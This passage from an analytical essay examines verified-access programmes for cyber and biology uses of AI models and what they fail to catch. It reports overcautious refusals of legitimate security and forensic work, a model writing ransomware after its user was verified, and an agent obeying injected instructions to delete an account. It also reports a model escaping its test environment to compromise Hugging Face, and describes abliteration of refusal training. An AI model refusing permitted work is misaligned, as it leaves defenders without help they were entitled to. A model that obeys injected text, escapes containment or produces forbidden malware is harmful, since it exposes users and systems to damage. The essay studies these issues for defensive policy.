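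OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, for vetted users in the highest tiers. OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and said it would rely on automated identity checks and objective criteria, though it still has to choose those criteria.

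The programme is now called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that the programme had gained "Blue" and "Red" tiers and another restricted model. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This addresses a weakness of these schemes, since a small hospital or water company may lack the money and staff to benefit from approval.

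Access for biologists is narrower. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals versions of Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI limits its equivalent to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety controls and intended work. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Biologists without a suitable institution would presumably still face that friction.

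### What verification misses

A verified identity makes a harmful purpose less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the extra checks won't prevent all misuse. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), the users that Anthropic blocked in September were scientists, whom a professional check would tend to approve. Their use of the model exposed them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that reviewing an account's history is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. Sometimes an actual attack also confirms what a user's requests were for.

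Verification can also remove more protection than the developer intended. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new configuration options in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. The tool blocked the question as a cybersecurity violation. Helton, who works in security, applied to the verification programme and was approved a few days later. The approval still forbade writing ransomware, but Claude Code then wrote some for him. He compares the scheme to the checks that banks must make on their customers, and says it "wasn't exactly robust". This is one person's experience from April, when the programme had a single level, but it includes both kinds of error: a harmless question was blocked before approval and a forbidden request was answered afterwards.

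AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a happier case, in which Anthropic blocked a researcher in the morning and approved them about three hours later. The newsletter calls the block correct. It also suggests, based on early approvals, that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or published vulnerabilities. That would favour established professionals over students and newcomers, who have the same need to learn but less public work to show.

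For some security work, a developer can check for permission instead of guessing at purpose. Breaking into a computer system is legitimate if its owner has agreed, and Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system has approved each test in advance. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, extend this idea to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. An agent's command to delete user 7731 may be routine or disastrous, depending on what the user had the authority to order, and this can't be determined from the command alone. Li and Zhao want a separate program to hold a record of that authority and check every action against it.

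Li and Zhao doubt that training can do the same job. They cite a model that other researchers had trained to reject malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. It carried out 78% of a set of such attacks, including the deletion of a user's account, which the untrained version had refused. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, nevertheless introduces a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Li and Zhao's objection has less force here because the model receives the limits as part of its task, although an outside check would still catch it when it ignored them. Neither approach works well for biology. A program can stop an agent from accessing the wrong server, but it can't control what someone does with an explanation of how to grow a virus.

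### Refusals during an attack

Delays matter most to defenders when an attack is already under way. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) gives the strongest example. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to do forensic work on the attack, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

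Bianco works for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products and has an interest in how customers buy and arrange their defences. His article gives no figure for how long the delay lasted or how often such refusals happen. Its advice that security teams measure how often their models refuse and have a fallback ready is still sensible. Most teams don't have Hugging Face's experience with open models, so they would find it harder to improvise.

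Anthropic's October expansion addresses part of this complaint, since Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis. But a team that applied only after discovering a break-in might wait two days, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused help with permitted work.

Bianco also argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. That is true of attackers who are content with open models, which he thinks have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But Anthropic reports that high demand is slowing its reviews for Red Team Access, which suggests that many professionals still find the restricted models worth waiting for. As long as the restricted models are better, attackers who can't get them are also at a disadvantage.

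### When anyone can download the model

Classifiers and identity checks work only while the developer runs the model, so they don't protect open-weight models. Refusal training is part of the released weights, but users can remove it, a process known as abliteration. The effects of filtering the training data usually last longer, but retraining can undo them too.

Narayanan and Kapoor had worked with a large group of researchers on a way to assess how much risk publishing a model adds. They found the added risk low for open models that automatically detect software vulnerabilities, because defenders can use the same tools, and substantial for nonconsensual intimate images, because the victim has no equivalent defence. The judgement about software is more than two years old and models have become far better at hacking since, so the assessment needs repeating for each new release.

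Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Blocking a request prevents harm only if the attacker can't get an equally good answer from a model on their own computer. Once an open model catches up, the block on the closed one mostly affects people who follow the rules. Restricting open models instead would hinder legitimate work. In its investigation, Hugging Face did the forensic work with a model whose developer couldn't block its requests.

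The safeguards on a closed model therefore delay misuse by roughly as long as the model's lead over the best open model. OpenAI gave this as a reason for starting its access programme. It expected many models with strong hacking skills to become widely available soon, some with open weights, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first. The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix the flaws that those models will find.
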